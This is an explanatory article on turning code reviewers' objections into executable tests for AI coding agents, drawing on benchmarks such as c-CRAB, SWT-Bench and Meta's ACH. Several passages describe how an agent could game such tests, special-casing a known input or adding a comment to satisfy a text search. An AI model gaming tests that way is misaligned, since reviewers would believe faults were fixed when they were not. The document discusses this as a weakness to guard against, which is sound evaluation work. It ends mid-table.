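# Turning reviewers' objections into executable tests for code written by AI agents

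## What does it mean to turn a reviewer's objection into a test?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is accepted and comments on what looks wrong. The author responds, usually by changing the code. For most of the history of software both were people, but now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that uses a large language model to read, edit, run and revise code with little human help. A reviewer who finds a fault in the agent's work can describe it in a sentence, which the agent then has to interpret. Or someone can turn the objection into a test, a small program that fails as long as the fault is there and succeeds once it is gone. The agent's next version has to pass that test.

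### Terms and roles

The code for a sizable program is kept in a shared collection of files. To change it, a developer or an agent opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits with a description. The edits stay separate from the main copy until somebody approves them. During review, reviewers comment on particular lines to report bugs, ask questions, express preferences or say thanks. An objection is a comment that claims, in ordinary language, that something in the change is wrong or missing.

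A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an answer) is meant to add two numbers. A test might call it with 2 and 2 and check the assertion that the answer is 4. If the assertion is false, or the program crashes before reaching it, the test fails. A project's collection of tests is called its test suite, and many projects run theirs automatically on every pull request. Passing a test shows only that the code gave the expected result on the inputs tested. For example, a function that multiplied its two numbers instead of adding them would also pass this test, because 2 times 2 is 4.

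Turning objections into tests involves three roles. The reviewer, human or AI, raises the objection. The test writer, also human or AI, turns it into a test. The implementing agent writes and revises the code. One model can fill more than one role, which saves effort, but a single misunderstanding can then end up in both the code and the test. The tests from a review form a test contract, and the implementing agent's code has to pass all of them before anyone accepts it.

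### One objection, worked through

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) contains a small, complete example from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots on the Telegram messaging service. A bot can show its user an inline keyboard, which the library's documentation describes as a sequence of rows, each row being a sequence of buttons. A keyboard with one row of two buttons looks roughly like `[["yes", "no"]]`, a list inside a list. The value `[1]` is a list, but it is malformed because it has the number 1 where the first row should be.

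The library has a function, `check_keyboard_type`, that returns True if a keyboard has the right shape and False if it doesn't. If it returns False, the code that builds the keyboard stops with a readable error message. A contributor opened a pull request to make the function also reject keyboards nested one level too deep. The new line checked whether `keyboard[0][0]`, the first item of the first row, was itself a sequence.

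A reviewer objected that "we haven't yet established that the rows are sequences as well", and added that `check_keyboard_type([1])` would raise an exception, meaning an error that halts the function before it gives any answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn this comment into a test. Without its error handling and its explanatory note, the test comes to this:

```python
def test_check_keyboard():
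    result = check_keyboard_type([1])
    assert result is False
```

The contributor's version crashes on `[1]`. Python evaluates `keyboard[0]`, gets the number 1, and then tries to take the first item of that number. Numbers have no items, so Python raises an exception, the function never returns False, and the test fails. The function is meant to detect malformed keyboards, but the bot's developer sees an obscure error about integers instead of the readable message.

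A correct fix changes the order of the checks. The function first goes through the rows and returns False as soon as it finds one that is not a sequence. It looks inside a row only after confirming that the row is a sequence. Given `[1]`, this version returns False and the test passes.

The library's own test suite tries more wrong inputs than the single one in the test that Zhang and colleagues print. In the copy of *test_replykeyboardmarkup.py* that the Debian operating system distributes, one test passes five wrong inputs to the code that builds a keyboard and requires the readable error each time. One of them is `[["button1"], 1]`, where the first row is valid and the second is a bare number. A function that checked only the first row would pass Zhang and colleagues' test but get this input wrong. Their test represents the reviewer's objection fairly, but the reviewer wrote "rows", in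 the plural, and the test checks only one of the inputs that the objection covers.

### A yardstick or a gate

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, c-CRAB, to grade AI review tools rather than anyone's code. It contains 234 tests derived from human comments on 184 pull requests. Each test fails on the code under review and passes once someone has fixed the issue. To score a tool, they let it review a pull request, give its comments to a separate coding agent that revises the code without seeing the tests, and then run the tests on the revised code. If a test passes, the tool has led the agent to the problem the human had noticed. The four tools they tried scored between 20.1% and 32.1%.

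The keyboard example shows why they turned objections into tests. OpenAI's Codex, reviewing the same pull request, made the human's complaint in different words, warning that inputs such as `[]`, `[[]]` or `[1]` could cause errors. Older benchmarks compare the wording of two comments. For these two, a standard measure of shared phrases gave 0 out of 100, and a measure of similarity in meaning gave about 55. The coding agent that followed Codex's comment passed the test, so the test detected an agreement that the text comparison had missed.

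The same test can also serve as a gate that an agent's code must pass before it goes any further. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a repair agent revises its patch up to five times against a fixed test bundle, using the results of each run as feedback. As soon as a patch passes, the controlling program submits it without asking the agent again. The gate is not absolute, because the agent may also submit a failing patch if the test looks incomplete, too specific or wrong. A model wrote the tests, which did not come from a reviewer's objections.

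A test's good record in a benchmark is weak evidence that it will work as a gate, because the two uses make very different demands. A benchmark can tolerate a few bad tests among 234, since each moves the score by less than half a percentage point. A bad gate blocks a good change or lets a faulty one through on a pull request that somebody cares about. An agent that can see the gate could also special-case it, writing code that recognises the input `[1]` and returns False without repairing anything, whereas the agent in c-CRAB can't see the tests.

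The practice has no settled name, and most of the evidence about it comes from research on its parts. *ReProAgent* (2026) turns bug reports into failing tests and keeps a test only if a check confirms that the failure matches the report. Bug reports resemble review objections, but they usually describe a failure that a user saw, while a reviewer may object to code that nobody has run yet. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examines whether generated tests help a weaker reviewer audit a stronger coding agent, and reports that some of the tests required too much and others too little. c-CRAB is closest to the full practice because its tests start from human objections.

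No published work appears to have studied the full loop, in which a human objects, someone turns the objection into a test, the agent revises its code against that test, and the human judges whether the new version answers the complaint. Zhang and colleagues write that what their tests mean for collaboration between coding, testing and reviewing agents "remains to be investigated".

### Why now

Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Review no longer keeps up because agents produce a thousand lines in moments and people still read at the same speed.

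Survey numbers fit this account. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of them, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, but 82% said developers still review most or all of it by hand before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the finding that review is the bottleneck.

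Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites figures from Meta showing that over the past year lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 106% and changes per developer per month by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), who have no review product to sell, find in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that large gains in writing code lead only partly to gains in released software, because the human steps in between limit them. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is low enough to make the two complements, so adding AI effort achieves little where human effort stays fixed. Their estimate covers all the human work between writing and release, so it cannot show how much of the delay is due to review. Still, under these conditions, letting a reviewer make a point once and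 having a machine enforce it afterwards looks attractive.

The idea is older than coding agents. In test-driven development, which Kent Beck set out in a 2003 book, a programmer writes a failing test, writes just enough code to make it pass, then tidies up. Acceptance-test-driven development applies the same method to behaviour that a customer or manager would recognise. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) extends it to products built on language models. Teams write "acceptance contracts" before they change the system, use release gates to block any version that fails a critical contract, and turn review findings and production failures into lasting tests, a step called failure conversion. Liang leaves it to others to test the scheme experimentally, and warns that the tests may encode incomplete requirements, that developers may fit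 the system to the tests, and that passing a gate may create false confidence.

In Beck's method, the programmer writes a test before the code to state what the code is meant to do. A test made from an objection is written after a reviewer has found fault with existing code, often by a third party. Some of the reviewer's meaning can be lost each time the work changes hands.

### Two rival claims

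People who favour the practice hold that a test settles a dispute that prose leaves open. If a reviewer tells an agent to handle malformed keyboards properly, the agent can reply that it has done so, and the reviewer then has to reread the code to find out. With the test, anyone can run the new version on `[1]` and get the same answer, even someone who could not have written either version. The reviewer needs to know what a wrong outcome looks like, but does not need to match the agent's skill or trust its account of its work. The test also stays in the suite and runs again on every later change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) similarly describes review by AI agents as a check comparable to compilation, which automatically accepts or rejects a program. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, asks for enough specification "to make correctness checkable", and a test contract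 is one way to supply it.

The opposing claim is that a test captures only part of an objection. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, a reply to *The End of Code Review*, Allspaw (2026) gives the case of an experienced engineer who reads a change and says "I don't understand this." Allspaw treats that confusion as a finding in itself, a sign that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear, and running the code on some input can't test for it. Cate (2026), who tried to build an automated gate from a team's past reviews, describes review in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* as subjective work presented with "the illusion of objectivity". On this view, even a good test captures only what its writer could state as an outcome, and once it passes, a busy team has little reason to go back for the rest of the objection. This is a bigger worry than a badly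 written test, which somebody can repair. In the LeadDev survey, 11% of respondents already said they mostly check that AI-generated code runs and passes its tests.

In another case from Zhang and colleagues, a change to PostHog, a web analytics product, stored a list of column names with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a TextField, which has no such limit, arguing that three 60-character names would run out of space. Anthropic's Claude Code also noticed the limit and suggested raising it to 400. A language model acting as judge counted the two comments as the same concern. The test distinguished them because it checks the source code for TextField. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, since the test captured precisely what the human had asked for. But the reviewer's reason was wrong. Three 60-character names total 180 characters, and Django, the framework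 involved, applies the limit to each name separately. Someone might have pointed this out in a written discussion, but the test includes only the remedy, so an agent working to pass it would have no argument to dispute.

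## How is an objection turned into a test, step by step?

The fullest published account of the procedure comes from c-CRAB, the benchmark behind the keyboard example. Zhang and colleagues worked from finished pull requests, so for every objection they had both the code the reviewer criticised and the later code that addressed the criticism. They could run each new test on both versions. Someone reviewing an agent's new code has only the criticised version, which makes it much harder to tell a good test from a bad one.

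### From comment to accepted test

Many review comments, such as thank-yous, raise no objection and can't be turned into tests. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to pick out the comments worth converting. To develop its instructions, two of them separately labelled 100 random comments as usable or not, then settled their disagreements. They counted a comment as usable if it named a specific problem that a programmer could act on and that somebody could verify objectively. The team then reworded the prompt until the model's precision on those 100 comments (the share of the comments it kept that the two researchers had labelled usable) reached a preset target. This target limits the share of unusable comments among those the model keeps, but not how many usable ones it discards. Precision may also be lower on the remaining comments, because the team measured it on the same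 100 they had used to refine the prompt.

Next, the researchers built a Docker image for each pull request so that the project could run. A Docker image is a self-contained package that holds an operating system, the project's code as it stood at review, and the other software the project needs. Scripts did most of this work by reading the files that list a project's dependencies. In older pull requests, those files often gave no version numbers, or only minimum ones, and installation failed years later. In those cases a coding agent worked out the right versions.

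GPT-5.2 then wrote the test. Its prompt contained the reviewer's comment, the changed lines that the comment referred to, and the full text of the file before and after the fix. The system ran the test on both versions of the project and kept it only if it failed before the fix and passed after it. A draft could fail this check by importing the wrong thing, crashing, or asserting something true of both versions. The model then received the error messages and tried again, for up to three attempts in all.

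The rule is short in symbols. In the notation that Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, use for a related task, $R$ is the code under review, $X$ is the change that later fixed it, and $R \circ X$ is the code with that change applied. Running a test $t$ gives either $P$ for pass or $F$ for fail. c-CRAB accepts $t$ only if

$$\text{exec}(t, R) = F \quad \text{and} \quad \text{exec}(t, R \circ X) = P.$$

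In the keyboard example, $R$ is the version that crashes on `[1]`, and $R \circ X$ is a version that returns False.

Requiring a test to fail on $R$ removes tests that the criticised code already passes, which would give an agent no reason to change anything. Requiring it to pass on $R \circ X$ removes tests that the actual repair can't satisfy, either because the test is broken or because it checks for something the reviewer never asked for. A bad test can still get through. Authors often answer several comments in one revision, so a test might pass on the later version because of an edit unrelated to the objection.

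In the last step, Zhang and colleagues checked whether an AI agent could pass the test without seeing it. They gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, the code under review and the human's comment, and asked it to improve the code. If none of its revisions passed within a fixed number of attempts, they dropped the test. They used the same agent to score the review tools, and they wanted a failure there to reflect bad advice, not a weak agent. The step also makes it less likely that a test depends on an unrelated edit or on an unstated detail, such as the name of a new function, because an agent working only from the code and the comment would be unlikely to pass such a test. It does not filter out tests that are too easy. After all the steps, 1,313 comments had yielded 234 tests.

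### Without a fixed version

In live review, the implementing agent hasn't written $X$ yet. The test writer has the comment and the faulty code, so they can apply just one part of the rule, $\text{exec}(t, R) = F$. This condition is the core of the fail-before check, which keeps a new test only if it fails on the code the reviewer objected to, and for the reason the reviewer gave.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) recreates these conditions in an experiment. Two test writers received review comments on twelve kinds of problem. Each comment came with the name of the function and the code as it stood at the time, and the test writers could run their tests only on that faulty code. In one case, the function `parse_quantity` turned the text `'-3'` into the number -3, and the reviewer wanted it to raise an error for any quantity that was not positive.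 One test writer had to write exactly three checks per comment, starting with the reviewer's example. The other had to write six to eight that covered the whole concern, including inputs the code should accept.

Both test writers had to settle points that the comments left open. One comment mentioned an "account name" without saying which key the program stored it under, so they supplied several possible keys. Another asked for a bound parameter, which passes a user's text to a database so that it can't be treated as a command. Database software marks these parameters in different ways, and both writers accepted any of them.

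The instructions for the shorter set warned against pinning down incidental details such as the wording of an error message. A small invented test for `parse_quantity` shows why:

```python
def test_negative_quantity():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="must be positive"):
        parse_quantity("-3")
```

The test passes only if the function raises a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value, with a message containing the words "must be positive". On the faulty code, the function returns -3 and raises nothing, so the test fails. This is the behavior the reviewer complained about, so the test meets the fail-before check, including the requirement that it fail for the right reason. But if the agent repairs the function so that it rejects -3 with the message "quantity has to be at least 1", the reviewer would be content and the test would still fail, because it requires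 different wording. Running the test on almost any correct fix would have exposed this mistake, which can't be found by running it on the faulty code.

AI test writers make this mistake on real projects. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tests from bug reports, then ran those tests on the developers' fixes. For Jackson Databind, a Java library, an agent reused a helper that checked for a particular error message, although the bug report required no such message. For ripgrep, a command-line search tool, an agent's test checked for line numbers in the output without turning on the option that prints them. Both tests still failed after the developers had fixed the bugs.

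The opposite mistake, a test that covers too little of the objection, is harder to catch. As with the keyboard test, one input is not enough. A function that lets zero through would pass a test that tries only `'-3'`. Yet that test would satisfy even c-CRAB's full rule, because it fails on the faulty code and passes on a correct fix. The rule checks the test against only those two versions of the code, not against other wrong versions that an agent might write next.

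The fail-before check is very easy to pass if nobody looks at why the test failed. Mündler and colleagues count any error as a failure, including a syntax error in the test itself, so a test that can't start would pass the check. They describe one better approach, used by an earlier test-writing tool called LIBRO, which runs several candidate tests and picks the one whose error most resembles the problem description.

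Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) study a tool called AssertFlip in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*. The tool has a model write a test that passes on the faulty code, then reverses the assertion. For `parse_quantity`, the test would first confirm that the function returns -3, then require that it does not. Because the test ran properly before the reversal, a missing import can't be what makes it fail afterwards. AssertFlip can still reverse an assertion about the wrong thing, so a model has to review the result.

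### Starting from planted faults

Meta's method starts from a general concern instead of a comment on particular lines of code. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), which takes a concern stated in ordinary language. The concern could come from an engineer, a manager, a regulation or a record of past bugs. In the reported deployment, the concern was privacy, and the text came from privacy faults that Meta had already found during development.

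ACH gives a language model the concern, a piece of the program with its existing tests, and an example of a past fault, and asks it to rewrite that piece with a similar bug. The result is a mutant, a copy of the program with a deliberate fault. ACH keeps a mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, since that means those tests would miss the fault. In a second prompt, ACH asks whether the mutant behaves differently from the original. Foster and colleagues found this step necessary because the model sometimes only added a comment announcing a bug and left the code that runs unchanged, as it did in 93 of the 381 mutants they examined by hand. In a third prompt, ACH asks for tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

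ACH accepts a test if $\text{exec}(t, R) = P$ and $\text{exec}(t, R \circ M) = F$, where $M$ is the planted fault. This reverses c-CRAB's rule, since ACH treats the present code as correct and guards it against later damage. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call such a test a hardening test, and call a test that exposes a fault in a new change a catching test. A hardening test can't support an objection to the code as it stands, because it has to pass on that code. It fits best in review after the agent has made the repair, when the reviewer wants to make sure nobody reintroduces the same kind of fault.

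Between late October and the end of December 2024, Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code that group related data and functions). It produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. ACH classified 4,660 of these as behaving differently from the original code, and generated 571 new tests from them. Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 tests in December and accepted 73% of them. They also rated 175 tests for relevance to privacy, and judged 9% definitely relevant and 27% possibly relevant.

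Those last two results are far apart because the engineers judged a test's usefulness separately from its relevance. They accepted a test if it was worth having, for example because it exercised non-trivial code that no other test reached, or because it covered an awkward special case. Even if they accepted every test they thought relevant, about half of the accepted tests had no clear connection to the concern that ACH had started from. Foster and colleagues had expected engineers to reject tests that were irrelevant to privacy, so they removed ten tests about a common kind of crash from the first Messenger trial. They stopped this screening once they saw what engineers would accept. Team habits also affected acceptance. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of their tests and WhatsApp engineers 56%, although the WhatsApp group rated slightly more of theirs as relevant.

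A high acceptance rate is therefore good evidence that a system writes useful tests, but weak evidence that those tests express the original concern. ACH turns a concern into a fault, then turns the fault into a test. Running the code confirms that the test catches the fault, but it can't confirm that the fault represents the concern, because that depends on how the model interpreted the concern. A team that measured its test contracts by how many tests reviewers approved could likewise mistake approval for evidence that the tests express the original concerns.

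Meta later adapted the method to changes awaiting review, which brought back the problem of the missing fix. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model infers what a change is for and lists ways it might go wrong. The system plants those faults in the version before the change, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the change itself. Any resulting failure is a weak catch, and it is also a strong catch if the code really is at fault. Of 811 tests generated this way, 52 produced a weak catch. Becker and colleagues went through 600 weak catches from their systems by hand and found many tests that failed for bad reasons. Some required a function to be called a certain number of times, and others relied on badly built stand-ins for other parts of the program.

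Language models acting as judges cut the human checking by about 70%. Becker and colleagues then contacted 41 engineers, who confirmed 8 real faults, 4 of them serious. A team checking tests made from objections should expect a higher proportion of real faults, because a reviewer has already pointed to a fault, whereas nobody had complained about the changes in this study. The way the engineers were questioned would still transfer well. Becker and colleagues described the changed behaviour in a sentence and asked whether it was intended, without showing any test code, and engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. A reviewer could confirm in the same way that a new test fails for the right reason, but a description of the current failure doesn't show whether the test would accept a good repair.

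### What bug reports show about the missing fix

The best measurements of how often the fail-before check misleads come from research on turning bug reports into tests. Later work followed the design of SWT-Bench (Mündler et al., 2024), which contains 1,983 bug reports and similar requests from popular Python projects, each with the code before the fix and the developers' eventual fix. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) explains that the test writer gets only the report and the old code, and that the benchmark uses the developers' fix only for scoring. The results are therefore a better guide to live review than those from c-CRAB, where the test writer could read the repaired file.

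It is uncertain how much seeing the fix helps a model write a test. Mündler and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 172 reports. Showing the model the correct fix and the files it changed raised its success rate from 8.1% to 10.5%, and showing it an incorrect fix raised the rate by the same amount. A fix was therefore of little use as a hint, at least for that model. In live review, the bigger problem with not having a fix is probably that nobody can run the test on the repaired code.

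A system succeeds on a report if at least one of its tests goes from failing to passing when the fix goes in, and none of them fails afterwards. The best system in the 2024 paper managed this for 18.5% of reports in a smaller subset, Lite. It wrote a test that failed on the old code for 46.4% of reports, but in most of those cases no such test passed on the fixed code. Only 19.2% of reports had one that did. Mündler and colleagues also used an agent's tests to filter its own bug fixes. This more than doubled the share of fixes that were correct, to 47.8%, but kept only a fifth of the correct ones.

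Tools that write tests have improved much since then. *ReProAgent* reaches 58.4% on Lite and 70.3% on Verified, a subset checked by hand, at an average cost of 14 cents a report. It divides the work into finding the faulty code, explaining the fault, planning the test and writing it. In one Django bug that it reproduced, a message saved with an empty label came back with no label. Its test saves such a message, reloads it and checks that the label is an empty string. LIBRO and another earlier tool both failed to capture this difference between an empty label and a missing one. LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reports a higher figure on Verified, 84%, for the company's own system.

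Kusama and colleagues extended the task to eight programming languages and tested newer models on 340 reports. The best combination was Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which succeeded on 65.3% of reports overall, 82.5% in Python and 52.5% in C++. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 56.5% overall. The table gives each system's results at the three stages, as percentages of all reports.

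| System | A test fails before the fix | A failing test then passes | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2024 (Python, Lite) | 46.4 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 84.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 79.4 | 65.3 |

The difference between the first and last columns shows what a fail-before check alone misses. Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one failing test for about 303 of the 340 reports. In 81 of those cases, or 27%, some test still failed after the developers' fix. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 33%. These sets of tests would have blocked the developers' own fix if they had been used as test contracts. The figures slightly overstate the number of wrong tests. For example, an agent wrote four new tests for Catch2, a testing tool for C++, that all passed on the fixed code. But they changed the combined output that an older test compared with a saved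 copy, so the older test failed.

Some of these errors arise because the test writer doesn't know enough about how the program runs, even when the report is clear. A report about Day.js, a library for handling dates, gave the exact input and the expected answer, but the bug appeared only if the test also fixed the current time and loaded certain plugins. Filippelli and colleagues sorted 435 failures by two tools that used small OpenAI models, and found mechanical problems and faulty test code more often than misread requirements. In one example of faulty test code, a test for the astronomy library Astropy checked only for an empty list. Revision can also spoil a correct test. An agent wrote a test that reproduced a bug in Express, a web framework, but after the agent edited it to satisfy the project's style rules, the test no longer exercised the reported behaviour. A procedure that lets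 the test writer revise, as c-CRAB's does, therefore needs to repeat its checks on the final version.

Objections may be harder to convert than bug reports because they usually contain less information. The reports in Kusama and colleagues' benchmark average 178 words, while the keyboard objection has 23. Mündler and colleagues found that longer descriptions generally led to more successful tests. But a reviewer attaches a comment to a particular line, so the test writer doesn't have to search the project for it, and in the keyboard case the reviewer also supplied the input that caused the crash.

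## Which objections can become tests, and which drop out?

Zhang and colleagues began with 1,313 comments that people had made on 671 pull requests, and ended with tests for 234 of those comments, or 18%. Each stage of their procedure removed comments for different reasons, some unrelated to whether a test was possible, so the 18% doesn't measure how much of code review tests can express.

### Where the other 1,079 comments went

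The filter removed the most comments of any step, 718, and left 595. It rejected thanks and questions, along with real concerns that a test couldn't reliably verify. Critics of the practice worry about losing those concerns, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate counts, so the total doesn't show how many were lost.

The next stage removed no comments because every remaining project could be set up to run. GPT-5.2 then wrote acceptable tests for 481 of the 595 comments and failed on 114. A patient programmer might have written acceptable tests for some of those. Others may have failed because a test had to pass on the later version of the code, which rules out any objection that the author never acted on.

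These numbers imply that GPT-5.2 converted at most about 81% of the objections, if the filter removed only chatter, and at least about 37%, if every comment the filter removed was a real objection.

The last stage removed 247 of the 481 cases because Claude Code couldn't pass the test without seeing it. The comment may have been too vague, the agent too weak, or the test too demanding. These objections were still testable, because each already had a test that distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code. A team using the tests as a gate could keep many of these cases by showing the agent the test, which would supply whatever the comment had left out.

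Probably more than 18% of objections can become some kind of test, but far fewer can become a test that runs the code.

### Running the code or reading it

Only 42 of the 234 tests are behavioural, meaning that they run the code on chosen inputs and check what it does, as the keyboard test does. The other 192 are structural. They search the source text for a pattern, or check that a function or setting with a certain name exists. Behavioural tests came from about 3% of the original comments, or 7% of those that passed the filter.

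The PostHog comment shows how much depends on this difference. The reviewer wanted a TextField in place of a field with a 200-character limit, and the test looked for that word in the source. A simplified version, invented here for illustration, might be:

```python
def test_column_type():
    source = Path("posthog/models/team/team.py").read_text()
    line = next(l for l in source.splitlines()
                if "live_events_columns" in l)
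    assert "TextField" in line
```

This test never stores a column name, so an agent could pass it by keeping the limit and adding a comment containing "TextField" at the end of the line. The test would also reject some valid fixes, such as keeping the original field type but removing its limit, which later versions of Django allow on PostgreSQL, the database PostHog uses here.

A behavioural test would store a long name and read it back:

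```python
def test_long_column_name(team):
    name = "x" * 500
    team.live_events_columns = [name]
    team.save()
    team.refresh_from_db()
    assert team.live_events_columns == [name]
```

On the criticised code, the database rejects the 500 characters and the test fails. The test passes with a TextField or any other fix that allows 500 characters. Claude Code's proposal to raise the limit to 400 would still fail, so this test distinguishes the two suggestions as well as the structural test does. However, a limit of 600 would pass, and no finite set of inputs can prove that there is no limit. The test also needs a running database, so it is harder to set up than a search for a word.

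The criticised code stores the three 60-character names in the reviewer's example without difficulty. A behavioural test built from that example would therefore pass on the old code, and the fail-before check would reject the test, revealing the reviewer's mistake before the agent changed anything. The structural test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it passes the check and the mistake goes undetected. A structural test like this checks for one remedy, which can be missing from code that doesn't have the fault.

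Some objections, however, are about the source text itself. In PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, a reviewer asked an author to write `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB`, to match the existing code. Both expressions check whether the program is running on Google's Colab service, so running the code may show no difference between them. A test that reads the source checks exactly what this reviewer asked for. The 192 structural tests may include many like this and many like PostHog's, so their number doesn't measure how often a better behavioural test was available.

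### Ten kinds of objection

Zhang and colleagues sorted the comments by hand into ten categories. The first two columns of the table follow their definitions, and the third is a judgement about what running the code could reveal.

| Category | What the objection concerns | Does a behavioural test suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Wrong results, regressions | Yes |
| Robustness | Unusual inputs and special cases | Yes |
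| Error handling | Exceptions, warnings, error messages | Yes, if exact wording doesn't matter |
| Security | Unsafe behaviour, exposed data | Often, if someone can write the attack |
| Compatibility | Other versions, systems or hardware | Yes, if the other system is available |
| Efficiency | Wasted time or memory | Sometimes, but timings vary from run to run |
| Testing | Missing, weak or unreliable tests | Indirectly, by planting a fault |
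| Design | Interfaces and links to other parts | Only once someone has chosen the design |
| Documentation | Errors or unclear wording in explanations | Rarely, except for examples that run |
| Maintainability | Readability, organisation, local habits | Rarely |

The twelve kinds of problem in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* all come from the upper part of this table. They include missing input checks, database injection, badly handled exceptions, values at the edge of a permitted range, and data that two parts of a program change without coordination. In each case, someone can name an input and a wrong outcome. The researchers chose such problems deliberately, so the study can't show how common they are in real reviews.

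An objection about testing needs an extra step. If a reviewer says the existing tests would miss a certain bug, someone can plant that bug, as Meta's ACH does, and see whether any test fails. Design objections are harder to test, because a test can call a function with the arguments the reviewer wants, but it can't show that the function should take those arguments.

Some examples in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) suggest that an objection can become a behavioural test even if it depends on knowing the project. They come from the code behind LangSmith, a product for monitoring AI applications that keeps many customers' data in one system. In one case, a change fetched and deleted a record by its number without checking which customer owned it. Noticing this required knowledge of a rule that applies across the whole project. Once the reviewer has pointed it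 out, though, a test can create a record for one customer, try to delete it as another, and check that it is still there. In another case, a rewritten service had lost a filter that the old one offered. A test could send the same filtered request to both services and compare the responses.

These cases are the strongest argument for the practice, because a person supplies knowledge that the agent lacked and a machine can apply it from then on. The objections that are hard to turn into tests are those where good and bad code behave the same when run, whether or not the reviewer needed to know the project to raise them.

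### How much of review concerns behaviour?

Older research suggests that most of the problems reviewers find don't affect how the program behaves. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews, counting as a defect anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality. About 75% of the defects had no effect on what the software visibly did, but made the code harder to understand or change. They pointed out that methods that work by running the program can't detect such defects. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (2014) found a similar ratio of 75 to 25 among more than 1,400 changes that resulted from review in two projects.

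Such defects can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job, one of them more poorly structured. Adding a function to the more poorly structured system took 28% longer, and fixing an error in it took 36% longer. A test contract made up only of behavioural tests would not distinguish between the two systems.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft and classified 570 comments from real review discussions there. Finding defects was the main reason the programmers gave for reviewing code, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned small logic errors. Reviewers also shared knowledge, kept colleagues aware of each other's work, and suggested different solutions. Much of this isn't objection, so it would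 never reach a test writer.

Behaviour accounts for a larger share of comments in studies from 2026. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to label 19,007 comments on pull requests written by AI agents. On a sample of 571, its labels matched a human's 79% of the time. The largest group, at 38.5%, covered correctness, logic and new features. Restructuring, documentation and style together made up 36%, and another 10% were requests for the agent to undo something.

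Haider and Zimmermann also compared accepted and rejected pull requests. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of the rejected ones and 3.1% of the accepted ones, while documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of the rejected ones and 12.5% of the accepted ones. This is some evidence that testable objections matter more to the final decision, although the comparison can't show that the comments caused the decisions.

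The highest figure comes from Meta. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 2,000 human comments. They found that 44.4% concerned correctness and reliability, 19.1% security and 6.6% performance. Tests often suit these subjects, which together account for 70% of the comments, nearly the reverse of the older ratio.

Reviewers may not have changed that much. Maddila and colleagues sampled only comments that had led the author to change the code, so they left out those that ended in discussion or refusal. The older studies were also selective, since they counted defects or resulting changes, and each study used its own categories. Among comments that people act on, the share about behaviour could plausibly range from a quarter to well over half, and it will vary by team.

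A smaller group of comments, those that name existing code the pull request didn't touch, is especially likely to need a structural test. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found such names in 6.5% of them. The true share is probably higher because the search missed many references. In one case, an agent had edited a guide to Phoenix, a tool for evaluating AI systems, and the reviewer replied that people more commonly use a different function, which was already in the project. Reviewers also tell authors to call an existing helper instead of writing a second one. If the two helpers give the same answers, no behavioural test can express that objection.

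### What AI reviewers notice

AI reviewers raise a different mix of objections than human reviewers do. The c-CRAB results from March 2026 cover four tools: Claude Code, Codex, Cognition's Devin Review, and the open-source PR-Agent. The table shows their published pass rates converted into numbers of tests.

| Tool | Comments made | Behavioural tests passed, of 42 | Structural tests passed, of 192 | All tests passed |
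|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 16 | 59 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 13 | 45 | 24.8% |
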